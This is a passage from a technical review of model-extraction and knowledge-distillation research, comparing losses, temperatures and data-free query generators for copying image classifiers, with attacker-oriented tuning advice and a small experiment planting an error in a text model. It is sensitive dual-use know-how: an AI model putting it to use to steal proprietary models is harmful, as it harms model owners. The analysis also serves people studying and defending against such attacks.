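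They also split the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves and trained teachers on one half. Students trained on the other half agreed with the teacher more often than students trained on the teacher's half, although they were less accurate. A teacher is very confident on images it was trained on, so its soft labels for those images add little to the true labels. An attacker may therefore lose little without the victim's training images, if the surrogate data come from the same distribution. Students trained on both halves did best, but even they agreed with the teacher on only about 85% of test images.

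Most of the mismatch between student and teacher came from the training itself. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the images used to train the student. They replaced one type of layer in the ResNet-20 so that identical weights would always give identical answers. After 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of them. After 5,000 epochs, far more than usual, it agreed on 83.3%. Only about two points of that gain came after the first 1,000 epochs, and switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, reduced agreement.

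They then started the student at a weighted average of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the average or less, training ended at a poor solution. At 37.5%, the loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement rose to nearly 100%, which shows that the student could match the teacher but that training had to start close to the teacher's weights to get there.

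Stanton and colleagues varied the temperature but otherwise used the same loss throughout, so their experiments don't show whether a logit loss would have produced a student closer to the teacher.

A good fit to the training images did not guarantee a good copy either. Students trained on images altered with a mixture of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes matched a single teacher on only 60% of those images. With the five-network teacher, the same mixture gave higher test agreement than some alterations that students fitted more closely. An attacker who compares two query sets by their final training loss could therefore pick the worse one.

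The gap found on CIFAR-100 also appears on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where students agreed with a single teacher on 85.5% of test images and with a five-network ensemble on 88.4%. Ensembles were easier to copy on every dataset Stanton and colleagues tried, possibly because averaging smooths the scores of unlikely classes.

### How much agreement comes from copying

Two accurate classifiers agree on many inputs simply because both are right. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three unrelated models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second model's higher agreement with the third doesn't make it a better copy, since neither the first nor the second learned from the third.

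As a control, they trained another student by the same procedure but with a different teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. Only the difference between the two students' agreement rates is evidence of copying. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the control student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. An extracted model that agrees with its victim on 80% of inputs may therefore have learned very little that is specific to that victim.

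The control's score depends partly on the architecture. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted the decision regions of separately trained networks in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* Repeated runs of one architecture gave very similar boundaries, whereas changing the architecture changed them visibly. An attacker who happens to choose the victim's architecture therefore gets some of the resemblance even without distillation. The paper also found that very narrow and very wide networks had reproducible boundaries, but the decision regions of networks just large enough to fit their training data broke up into many small pieces that differed from run to run. A victim of that size would be hard to copy closely, because its boundaries depend so much on chance.

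Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) centred their study, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, on such controls. They trained over 4,000 models with nine architectures on seven datasets of images, sounds and text. Their loss combined the KL loss with cross-entropy on the true labels, and the KL term had a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. One control learned from the true labels alone. In the experiments where student and teacher had the same architecture, this control also started from the teacher's initial weights and differed from the teacher only in the order of the training data. The other control used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's soft labels with equal probabilities for all classes.

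The table gives test agreement with the first teacher in each experiment. The result for the uniform-target control is from the best of the three weights, and the result for the distilled student is from the weight of 0.9.

| Experiment | True labels only | Uniform targets | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
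| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50, augmented teacher | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| Shakespeare, next character, Nano-GPT | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 73.6% | 74.1% | 76.5% |

Distillation increases fidelity by between zero and six points over the better control. On house numbers, a model that never saw the teacher's answers matched the distilled student's 95.8%, so distillation doesn't explain that high score.

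The two TinyImageNet rows show that the benefit of distillation depends on how closely the teacher has fit its training images. The ordinary teacher had learned them almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 99.98% and a loss of 0.0014. Its soft labels on those images were therefore nearly the same as the true labels, so distillation was close to ordinary training. For the other teacher, Mason-Williams and colleagues randomly altered the training images. This raised its training loss to 0.67, and distillation added six points. Attackers usually query the victim with images it has not learned, so their situation is probably closer to the second case.

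### Students copy errors more than correct answers

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately on inputs the teacher got right and those it got wrong. When students did copy the teacher, their agreement with it rose more on its errors than on its correct answers. In the Shakespeare experiment, agreement rose by as much as 10 points on errors and by just over 2 on correct answers. With the augmented TinyImageNet teacher, agreement on errors rose by about 12 points. Errors made up 36% of that teacher's answers, so this rise accounts for roughly four of the six points that distillation added to overall agreement.

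They explain this with the gradient. If the teacher's part of the loss has weight α, then at T = 1 the gradient with respect to the student's logit for a wrong class k is

qₖ − αpₖ

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The true label contributes nothing that would raise this logit. Any probability that the teacher gives to the wrong class therefore pushes the student towards it, and nothing else in the loss does. For the correct class, the label and the teacher push in the same direction, so a student without the teacher learns much the same thing.

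Another, simpler reason to expect an imbalance is that the controls already agree with the teacher on most of what it gets right. The augmented TinyImageNet teacher and the control that learned from true labels were almost equally accurate, at about 64%, and disagreed on 19.6% of images. Because their accuracies were so close, the teacher alone was right on about as many images as the control alone. At most about half of the disagreements can therefore be on images the teacher classified correctly, so the control disagreed with the teacher on at most about 15% of its correct answers and at least about 27% of its errors. Distillation had much more room to raise agreement on errors, which could account for much of the asymmetry.

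Mason-Williams and colleagues present the copying of errors as a safety problem. For an attacker who wants fidelity, it is the whole point.

They also showed that a student can pick up one particular error. They trained a text model on a version of Shakespeare in which every "the" had become "tha". When tested, it wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Models that had not learned from it wrote "tha" about 106 times. The students depended heavily on how much of the loss came from the teacher:

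| Weight of the teacher's answers | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

With 90% of the weight on true labels, the planted error did not transfer at all. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that adding true labels to the loss did not reliably raise agreement. With ensembles as teachers, a weight of 0.1 on the true labels helped slightly, but most larger weights reduced both agreement and accuracy. An attacker who wants fidelity and has true labels for the queries should therefore give those labels little or no weight.

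The student's size affected its agreement with the teacher more on errors than on correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the student's width in the Shakespeare experiment from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At a teacher weight of 0.9, the gain in agreement on correct answers grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the gain on errors grew by a factor of more than five. A replica that is too small may therefore perform the task reasonably well but fail to reproduce most of the victim's mistakes.

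### The conflict over temperature

A higher temperature gives more weight to classes to which the teacher assigns low probability. The three main studies seem to contradict each other on whether this makes the student a better copy.

Kim and colleagues varied the loss more than the other researchers covered here. On CIFAR-100, they distilled a teacher with 78.9% test accuracy into a smaller student, using soft-label or logit losses without true labels.

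| Loss | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL, T = 1 | 72.9% | 99.3% |
| KL, T = 3 | 74.2% | 95.1% |
| KL, T = 5 | 74.9% | 92.6% |
| KL, T = 20 | 75.2% | 92.8% |
| KL, T → ∞ | 75.5% | 92.7% |
| Squared logit | 75.5% | not reported |

Ordinary training on true labels gave 72.7%, so KL at T = 1 barely helped. The squared logit loss did best for four of the five student architectures and tied for best on the other, although for the largest student the best and worst results were only half a point apart. Higher temperatures also brought the student's logits closer to the teacher's on the training images, and the squared logit loss brought them closest. It also produced a better calibrated student, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 10.5%, compared with 14.4% for KL at infinite temperature and 8.4% for the teacher.

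Stanton and colleagues directly measured student-teacher agreement on CIFAR-100 and found it was higher at T = 4 than at T = 1. At T = 1, a student of a three-network ensemble was no better than a student of a single network.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet, with a teacher weight of 0.9, agreement fell from 76.5% at T = 1 to 73.6% at T = 2, no higher than for the control trained only on true labels. When a smaller student learned from the Shakespeare model, agreement was 78.6% at T = 1, 77.0% at T = 2 and 75.5% at T = 4, compared with 74.8% for the control.

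A missing T² factor could have produced these results. Without it, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 4 makes the teacher's term in the loss roughly 16 times weaker relative to the true-label term. Mason-Williams and colleagues print the loss formula without this factor, though they later describe the formula as including the usual T² factor.

Their uniform-target control makes it possible to check which is right. In the Shakespeare experiment, there are 65 possible characters. Suppose that the likeliest one comes next 75% of the time, that the other 64 share the rest equally, and that the teacher's probabilities reflect this. A control with a weight of 0.9 on uniform targets settles where the two parts of its gradient cancel:

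0.1 (q₁ − 0.75) + 0.9 (c/T) (q₁(T) − 1/65) = 0

Here q₁ is the control's probability for the likeliest character, q₁(T) is the same probability at temperature T, and c is T² if the factor is included and 1 otherwise. The solution can be compared with the Euclidean distance that Mason-Williams and colleagues report between the control's and the teacher's probabilities.

| | Calculated with T² | Calculated without T² | Reported |
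|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| T = 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The example is crude, but the two predictions for T = 2 are far apart, and the reported value is close to only one. The text experiment almost certainly included the factor, so its absence from the printed formula does not explain the conflict.

The true labels in the loss are probably not the explanation either. When Kim and colleagues used the same kind of mixture, raising the temperature from T = 1 to infinity increased accuracy by only 0.4 points with a weight of 0.1 on the teacher, but by 2.5 points with a weight of 0.9, nearly as much as without any true labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues also used a weight of 0.9, but saw agreement fall.

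Part of the conflict disappears when each measure is considered separately. On ImageNet, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2 brought the student's full set of probabilities closer to the teacher's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which fell from 0.106 to 0.081. Only agreement on the top class got worse. In the Shakespeare experiment, the student's ranking of all the characters moved closer to the teacher's as the temperature rose, but its top choice matched the teacher's less often. The theory predicts this pattern for a student that cannot match the teacher in every respect.

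Kim and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. Their student learned only from the teacher, so it could hardly have reached 99.3% training accuracy at T = 1 unless the teacher was right on almost all the training images. When the student's training accuracy fell to 92.7% at infinite temperature, its agreement with the teacher on those images must have fallen by a similar amount, even though its logits had moved closer to the teacher's. For test images, they report only accuracy. Because the teacher was wrong on 21% of these, the accuracy figures don't show whether agreement rose too.

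The teacher's confidence may explain the rest. Stanton and colleagues argue that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher is on the student's training images. Their 56-layer teachers were almost certain about every training image, so the soft labels at T = 1 put nearly all the probability on the top class, and T = 4 raised the probabilities of the other classes. The Shakespeare teacher predicted only 72% of its training characters correctly. Its predictions were already soft at T = 1, and a higher temperature shrank the differences between the most likely characters.

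Two other results bear on this explanation, but neither settles it. When Kim and colleagues stopped one teacher's training early, at 53.8% training accuracy, the ranking of the losses reversed. Student accuracy was highest at T = 0.5 (52.1%) and lowest with the squared logit loss (49.2%). This fits the explanation, but a student can gain accuracy by failing to copy a bad teacher's mistakes, so the most accurate student may have copied the teacher least closely. Stanton and colleagues found evidence against the explanation. T = 4 still worked best with their 20-layer teachers, which were much less confident than the 56-layer ones, although lower temperatures now worked too. A proper test would vary the teacher's confidence and the temperature together and measure test agreement against a control.

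Until someone runs that test, the explanation gives an attacker a hint about which temperature to use. If the victim gives one class a probability close to 100% on nearly every query, a temperature of around 4 is worth trying. If its answers are already spread over several classes, T = 1 is the safer choice for agreement on the top class.

### How the amount of data changes the picture

In most of these experiments, the student had all the teacher's training data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount and compared students taught by the teacher with students trained on true labels for the same images. Distillation helped most when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the training images, the label-trained student reached 35.4% test accuracy and the distilled student 60.8%. With all the images, the figures were 74.4%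 and 76.5%.

This limits Mason-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that distillation works largely by discouraging overconfidence, which they based on a uniform-target control that was often more accurate than the distilled students. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested a similar method, label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to all the others. On CIFAR-100, it added about half a point of accuracy regardless of the amount of data, whereas distillation added 25 points with a tenth of the images. When the student has few examples, the teacher's probabilities evidently contain information that uniform ones do not. Replacing the soft labels with the teacher's hard labels also reduced the gain in accuracy, most of all when data was scarce, as it is for attackers with a small query budget.

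Lanzillotta and colleagues found that agreement with the teacher rose along with accuracy, and they suggest that matching the teacher drives the improvement. This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because a student that improves by 25 points must also agree more with an accurate teacher, even one it did not learn from. Their comparison student learned from true labels, so it does not rule out this explanation. A student of a different teacher, as in the control that Stanton and colleagues used, would have done so.

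Lanzillotta and colleagues also used a synthetic extension of CIFAR-10 to give students up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had learned from. The gap between training agreement and test agreement shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images. At that rate, an attacker needs four times as many queries to halve the gap. But more queries did not produce a perfect copy, as training and test agreement converged below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the training settings for these networks. Stanton and colleagues found a similar limit on CIFAR-100, where the student could not fully match the teacher even on its own training images.

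In the same experiments, higher temperatures gave better test accuracy and lower training agreement. The printed loss again lacks the T² factor, so the gradients may have shrunk as the temperature rose, slowing training. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that changes in the gradient may be the cause. Gradient changes are unlikely to be the only cause, because Kim and colleagues included the factor and their students' training accuracy also fell at higher temperatures.

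### Which losses the experiments compared

| Study | Losses compared | Measures reported for each loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | KL at several temperatures, squared logit | Test accuracy, logit distance on training images |
| Stanton and colleagues | KL at several temperatures | Test accuracy, test agreement |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | KL at T = 1, 2 and 4, mixed with true labels | Test accuracy, test agreement and other similarity measures |
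| Lanzillotta and colleagues | KL at T = 0.1 to 100, squared logit in place of infinite T, teacher's hard labels | Test accuracy, and training agreement by temperature |

Kim et al. compared the KL loss with the squared logit loss most directly, but they did not measure agreement. Stanton et al. and Mason-Williams et al. measured test agreement, but used only the KL loss to match outputs. None of the four studies tested the L1 logit loss. The effect of temperature is therefore the only direct evidence here on how the loss changes test agreement, and it was about three points in Mason-Williams et al. That is half of the six points that distillation added at most, so the choice of loss can substantially affect the agreement that comes from copying, even when it hardly changes total agreement.

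## Loss ablations in data-free extraction

The main evidence for the L1 logit loss, which the distillation experiments did not test, comes from data-free extraction. When Truong and colleagues replaced the KL loss with L1, the replica's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.7% to 88.1%, whereas temperature changed accuracy by only a few points in distillation. However, the loss in a data-free attack also determines which queries the attacker sends, so the two replicas learned from different images.

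### How the loss shapes the queries

The attack trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image x. The attacker sends x to the victim, runs it through the replica and computes the loss between the two answers. Training changes the replica's weights to lower this loss and the generator's weights to raise it:

min over the replica, max over the generator: average of L(victim(x), replica(x)), with x = generator(z)

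The generator therefore produces images on which the replica still matches the victim poorly. Once the replica has learned from these images, the loss on them is low and the generator has to produce different ones. The images don't need to resemble real ones, and Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between theirs and the victim's training data.

This design comes from data-free distillation, in which the student's trainer lacks the original data but can compute the teacher's gradients. Fang and colleagues used it with an L1 loss in 2019, and Truong and colleagues adopted that loss from them. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) describes a similar attack, developed at about the same time, that uses the KL loss for both networks.

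The two losses favour different queries. Here are two possible queries to a victim with three classes:

| Query | Victim's logits | Replica's logits | L1 logit loss | KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top class | 10, −5, −5 | 7, −3.5, −3.5 | 6 | 0.00005 |
| Different top class | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 | 0.42 |

L1 is higher for the query on which both models are almost certain of the same class, while KL is higher for the one on which they disagree. Judged by this example alone, KL would be the better guide to where the replica's boundary is wrong. But the generator is trained by following the gradient of the loss, not by selecting from finished images, and the case for L1 rests on the size of that gradient.

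The KL loss and cross-entropy on soft labels are interchangeable for training the replica, but not for training the generator. They differ by the entropy of the victim's output, which the generator can change by producing different images. A generator trained to maximize cross-entropy could therefore raise the loss by producing images for which the victim's output has high entropy, even if the replica already matched the victim perfectly.

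To train the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which depends on the victim's hidden weights. Both attacks estimate it by forward differences. The attacker shifts the image by a small step ε in a random direction u, queries the victim again and computes

gradient ≈ d × (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε × u

where d is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Kariyappa and colleagues averaged this over ten random directions. Truong and colleagues used only one, which left five out of every seven queries for training the replica. A single random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with an average cosine of about 0.014, but the formula always gives it the sign that raises the loss. That turned out to be enough. When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign at random half the time, the replica's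 accuracy never exceeded 20%.

### The vanishing-gradient argument

Truong and colleagues argue that the KL loss gives the generator too small a gradient once the replica is close to the victim. Their derivation compares the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image, written ∇ here. For the L1 logit loss,

∇L(L1) = Σᵢ sign(vᵢ − sᵢ) (∇vᵢ − ∇sᵢ)

For the KL loss, they write the victim's probability as pᵢ = qᵢ(1 + δᵢ), so that δᵢ approaches zero as the replica improves. Since log(1 + δᵢ) is then close to δᵢ, differentiating the loss gives

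∇L(KL) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ (∇pᵢ − ∇qᵢ) − Σᵢ ∇qᵢ

The last sum is zero because the replica's probabilities always add up to one. The next step replaces the gradients of the probabilities with gradients of the logits. The matrix of derivatives that connects them has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it cannot lengthen a vector. Truong and colleagues conclude that the KL gradient is no longer than

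Σᵢ δᵢ (∇vᵢ − ∇sᵢ)

The KL gradient has the same bracketed terms as the L1 gradient, but it multiplies each one by the shrinking δᵢ instead of by 1 or −1.

Suppose, for example, that the victim's logits are 0.5 and −0.5 and the replica's are 0.6 and −0.6, and that some change to the image pushes the replica's two logits apart at a rate of 1 each without changing the victim's. Along this change, the slope of the L1 logit loss is 2 and that of the KL loss is 0.075. For a better replica with logits 0.51 and −0.51, the L1 slope is still 2, but the KL slope drops to 0.008.

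Truong and colleagues call the general claim a hypothesis and concede that "it does not seem possible to prove this result rigorously" without further assumptions. It fails, for example, when both models' logits respond identically to a change in the image, because every bracket is then zero and so is the L1 gradient, while the KL gradient usually isn't. The derivation also mistakenly takes the softmax matrix outside the sum over classes, even though softmax mixes the classes. Carrying the matrix through the sum replaces δᵢ with roughly pᵢδᵢ, which makes the KL gradient smaller still, so the mistake does not weaken the conclusion.

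The measurements are consistent with the hypothesis. During training, the KL gradient with respect to the image shrank considerably as the replica's accuracy approached the victim's, while the L1 gradient shrank later and less. Truong and colleagues also hypothesize that the small gradients caused the lower accuracy.

Their choice of training algorithm makes this second step less certain. They trained the generator with Adam, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If all the gradients become ten times smaller, Adam's steps soon return to about their former size. Uneven shrinking would still matter, because queries on which the replica is already good would contribute almost nothing to the generator's update, but this may not be harmful, since the attacker wants the other queries anyway. They trained the replica with stochastic gradient descent, which has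 no such correction, so small KL gradients do slow its training. The damage may therefore have occurred partly or entirely in the replica's training.

*Data-Free Adversarial Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on networks that classify graphs, extends the argument to squared error, whose gradient also shrinks with the error. It reports that absolute error improved the student significantly compared with other losses. Truong and colleagues did not include a squared logit loss in their comparison.

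### The ablation and what it implies for agreement

An ablation changes one component of a method to measure how much it contributes. Truong and colleagues attacked two victim models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The victims had 34 layers and the replicas had 18. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
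| Queries | 20 million | 2 million |
| Victim | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| L1 on centred logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| KL | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| L1 on uncentred log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| Their reconstruction of MAZE | 45.6% | 91.1% |

They did not report agreement, but it can differ from the extracted model's accuracy by at most the victim's error rate, which was 4.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on SVHN.

| Possible agreement with the victim | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
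|---|---|---|
| L1 on centred logits | 83.6% to 92.6% | 91.4% to 99.0% |
| KL | 72.2% to 81.2% | 80.9% to 88.5% |

The ranges do not overlap on either dataset, so the L1 replicas were more faithful on ordinary test images. The size of their advantage is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points on CIFAR-10.

It is harder to say that L1 was the cause. Truong and colleagues always used the same loss, L1 or KL, for both the generator and the replica. They tested both losses with the same training settings, although preliminary experiments had suggested that accuracy could be sensitive to those settings. They also report only one accuracy for each combination and don't indicate how much it varies between runs.

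*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such settings can matter. It uses most of Truong and colleagues' settings, including five replica updates for each generator update. With the same loss throughout, its CIFAR-10 replicas reached 91.3% at this ratio, but only 66.6% with one replica update per generator update and 76.1% with ten. If KL needs a different ratio or learning rate from L1, a comparison at settings that suit L1 could easily produce a gap of 11 points.

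The SVHN result also suggests that something was wrong with the KL run beyond the loss. After two million queries from a generator, it reached 84.7%, hardly better than the 84.1% that Truong and colleagues obtained by querying an SVHN victim with random noise.

### Why L1 needs centred logits

To use L1, Truong and colleagues recover the victim's logits by subtracting the mean of its log-probabilities from each one. If the victim's logits are 2, 0 and −2, its log-probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Their mean is −2.14, and subtracting it gives back the original logits.

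Now let the replica's logits be 0, 1 and −1, which puts the wrong class on top. The L1 gradient depends only on whether each logit is too high or too low, so the choice of target changes the direction of training:

| Target | Replica's errors | L1 moves the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Centred: 2, 0, −2 | −2, +1, +1 | up, down, down |
| Uncentred: −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 | +0.14, +3.14, +3.14 | down, down, down |

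With the centred target, the first step raises the correct class and lowers the other two, whereas with the uncentred target all three logits fall together and keep their order until the first logit reaches its target. The shift also varies between images. For victim logits of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, it is 1.11 rather than 2.14. The replica therefore has to learn to predict a quantity that has no effect on any answer. The KL loss avoids this problem because it compares only probabilities.

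Uncentred targets can also steer the generator toward the wrong images. A replica that returned the victim's exact logits would have an uncentred L1 loss of 6.4 on this image, and a loss of 30 on an image with victim logits of 10, −5 and −5. The generator could therefore raise the loss by producing images on which the victim is very confident, even if the replica agrees with the victim on them.

On CIFAR-10, leaving out the centring lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 73.2%, slightly below KL. This is evidence that gradient size is not the whole explanation, since the uncentred L1 loss has the same kind of gradient but did no better than KL. On SVHN, however, the uncentred version reached 94.4%, almost as high as the centred one and well above KL. Truong and colleagues do not explain the difference. The SVHN victim is much easier to copy, as the result with random noise shows, so the replica may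 have had enough capacity and queries to learn the shift as well.

### The dispute over MAZE

MAZE uses KL, so its results are evidence of whether that loss can work in data-free extraction. Kariyappa and colleagues report much better results for the attack than Truong and colleagues obtained when they reimplemented it from its description.

| | Queries | Victim | Replica | Share of victim's accuracy |
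|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAZE's own figures | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, reconstruction | 20 million | 95.5% | 45.6% | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 attack | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% | 0.94 |
| SVHN, MAZE's own figures | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% | 0.99 |
| SVHN, reconstruction | 2 million | 96.2% | 91.1% | 0.95 |

Truong and colleagues describe the reconstruction as their best effort and say that the MAZE team declined to share its code. The KL loss cannot be the only reason for the low score, because Truong and colleagues' own attack with KL scored 31 points higher on the same CIFAR-10 victim. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) nevertheless lists the reconstruction's 45.6% as MAZE's result in its main comparison.

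If MAZE's own figures are right, KL and L1 produced equally accurate CIFAR-10 replicas from 30 million queries. But the attacks differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair comparison of losses. MAZE, which used KL, attacked a smaller, less accurate victim than Truong and colleagues did with L1, trained a replica with a different architecture, and used more random directions to estimate each gradient. It also used experience replay, which Truong and colleagues did not, storing past queries and continuing to train the replica on them. Replay requires no further queries and improved accuracy by an average of 7.3% across four datasets. Without it, a replica can forget what it learned from earlier queries as the generator's outputs change, so replay may have made up for a weakness in the KL runs.

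Kariyappa and colleagues also replaced the estimated gradients with the victim's true ones. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.8% with reduced query budgets but made a negligible difference at 30 million queries. Their replicas came close to their victims' accuracy even though the generator learned by plain gradient descent from a KL loss, the combination in which vanishing gradients should do the most harm.

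### Separating the generator's objective from the replica's

Sanyal and colleagues came closest to isolating the replica's loss, because their generator was not trained to increase the disagreement between replica and victim. They first trained it on 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of overlapping shapes. They then trained it to make images that a discriminator network could not distinguish from the drawn ones, and to spread those images evenly over the classes, as classified by the replica.

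They then trained replicas with L1 and with KL, which gives a second comparison on CIFAR-10. All four replicas had 18 layers, learned from soft labels and copied 34-layer victims that were about 95.5% accurate. Both attacks had a standard budget of 20 million queries.

| Replica's loss | Generator seeks disagreement (Truong and colleagues) | Generator imitates drawings (Sanyal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
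| L1 logit | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| KL | 76.7% | 88.4% |

The advantage of L1 fell from 11.4 points to 2.8. Changing the attack improved the KL replica by almost 12 points and the L1 replica by 3, so a replica trained with KL now matched the best one from the original ablation. The most natural reading is that KL hurt the replica mainly by making the queries worse. However, the two columns come from different groups with different training settings, and the replica still influences the generator because it is used to assess how evenly the images cover the classes.

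An accuracy advantage of 2.8 points is also too small to show which replica has higher fidelity. The victim errs on 4.4% of test images, so the KL replica could still agree with it more often. The gap is not large compared with the differences between reruns of a single attack. Beetham and colleagues retrained Sanyal and colleagues' soft-label attack on their own victim and reported an accuracy of 88.5% in their main results and 83.0% in their supplement. Sanyal and colleagues had reported 91.2%.

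Other attacks avoid the victim's gradients by training two replicas. If the replicas give different answers to an image, at least one of them must differ from the victim, so the generator looks for images on which they disagree. Beetham and colleagues justify this with the triangle inequality. For replicas S₁ and S₂ and victim V,

‖S₁(x) − S₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖S₁(x) − V(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − V(x)‖

The distance between the replicas is a lower bound on their combined error, and the attacker can compute its gradient exactly without querying the victim. According to Truong and colleagues, Fang and colleagues had called the teacher's gradients "indispensable" early in training. But if both replicas make the same mistake, they produce no signal.

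Beetham and colleagues used L1 throughout and reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) used a similar pair of replicas but trained them with cross-entropy on soft labels, which gives a replica the same gradient as the KL loss. Its generator maximised the standard deviation between the two replicas' probabilities, with an added term for class diversity. Over five runs, it averaged 94.0%, compared with the victim's 95.5%, and needed only about 3.1 million queries to match the original L1 attack's 88.1%.

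DisGUIDE shows that the KL gradient can train an excellent replica when the generator has its own objective. It does not show that KL is better than L1, because it did not test L1 in the same attack. It also used experience replay and took the average of the two replicas as its final model, both of which are likely to raise accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the choice of generator made an even greater difference. Beetham and colleagues used L1 loss in two attacks on a victim with 78.0% accuracy. Truong and colleagues' method reached 26.5%, and an attack with two replicas reached 45.3%. Beetham and colleagues attribute the difficulty of CIFAR-100 to the generator, since nothing in its objective makes it cover all 100 classes.

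### When the victim returns only hard labels

If the victim returns only its top class, attackers usually train the replica with cross-entropy on these hard labels. Estimating gradients with forward differences largely fails in this setting, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes the victim's top class, so the estimate reflects only the replica.

Sanyal and colleagues designed their generator for this situation. Their copy of the CIFAR-10 victim reached 84.5% accuracy with eight million queries. The choice of queries again had a large effect. In experiments on smaller networks, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1% when they stopped updating the discriminator, and the class-diversity term added about six points.

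DisGUIDE (Rosenthal et al.) gives the cleanest measure of what the attacker loses without soft labels. Using cross-entropy and eight million queries on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.4% with soft labels and 87.9% with hard labels. For a CIFAR-100 victim and ten million queries, the figures were 69.5% and 58.7%. Hard-label results were also less consistent, with the 95% confidence interval on CIFAR-10 widening from about ±0.2 points to ±1.7.

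Beetham and colleagues report one more exchange of losses, in the supplement to their paper. To run Truong and colleagues' attack on hard labels, they first replaced L1 with cross-entropy, which gave 56.4% on CIFAR-10. They then tried a multi-margin loss. For victim class c, this adds up

max(0, 1 − s꜀ + sⱼ)

over all other classes j and divides by the number of classes. A class stops contributing once its logit is at least 1 below that of the victim's class. Accuracy rose to 68.4%. In their own two-replica attack, which had reached 78.7% with cross-entropy, the same change lowered accuracy.

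The pattern resembles the one for L1 and KL. Truong and colleagues train both networks with a single loss, so changing it presumably changed the queries as well, and the effect was 12 points. In the two-replica attack, the generator always uses the L1 distance between the replicas, and changing the replicas' loss did not help. A ranking of losses from one data-free attack therefore may not hold for another.

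### How well the boundaries match

All these figures come from ordinary test images, most of which lie far from any decision boundary. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) proposed a measure of how closely the student's and teacher's probabilities agree near those boundaries, where the match is most likely to fail. Like Fang and colleagues, Micaelli and Storkey distilled without data, training a generator to find images on which student and teacher differ. By their measure, the resulting student matched its teacher significantly better than a student distilled on real data. They compared sources of queries, not losses, but the finding suggests that queries chosen for disagreement teach the replica about boundaries that real images rarely approach.

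In related work on extraction, Beetham and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test images to fool a replica, changing each pixel value by at most 3 on a scale of 255, then counted how often the altered images also fooled the victim. A high success rate suggests that the two models' decision boundaries are close together. The table shows results for projected gradient descent, which alters each image in many small steps along the replica's gradient.

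| Model used to alter the images | Victim's answers | Accuracy | Victim fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-replica attack | Soft labels | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Truong and colleagues' attack | Soft labels | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Sanyal and colleagues' attack | Soft labels | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| Sanyal and colleagues' attack | Hard labels | 79.6% | 72.4% |
| Two-replica attack | Hard labels | 78.7% | 62.2% |
| Truong and colleagues' attack | Hard labels | 68.4% | 54.7% |
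| Separate model trained on the victim's data | None | not reported | 55.0% |

The same procedure succeeded 96.8% of the time with the victim's own weights and 55.0% of the time with a separate model trained on the victim's training data but not on its outputs. The best replica came much closer to the victim's rate than the separate model did, although its generator produced every query from random numbers.

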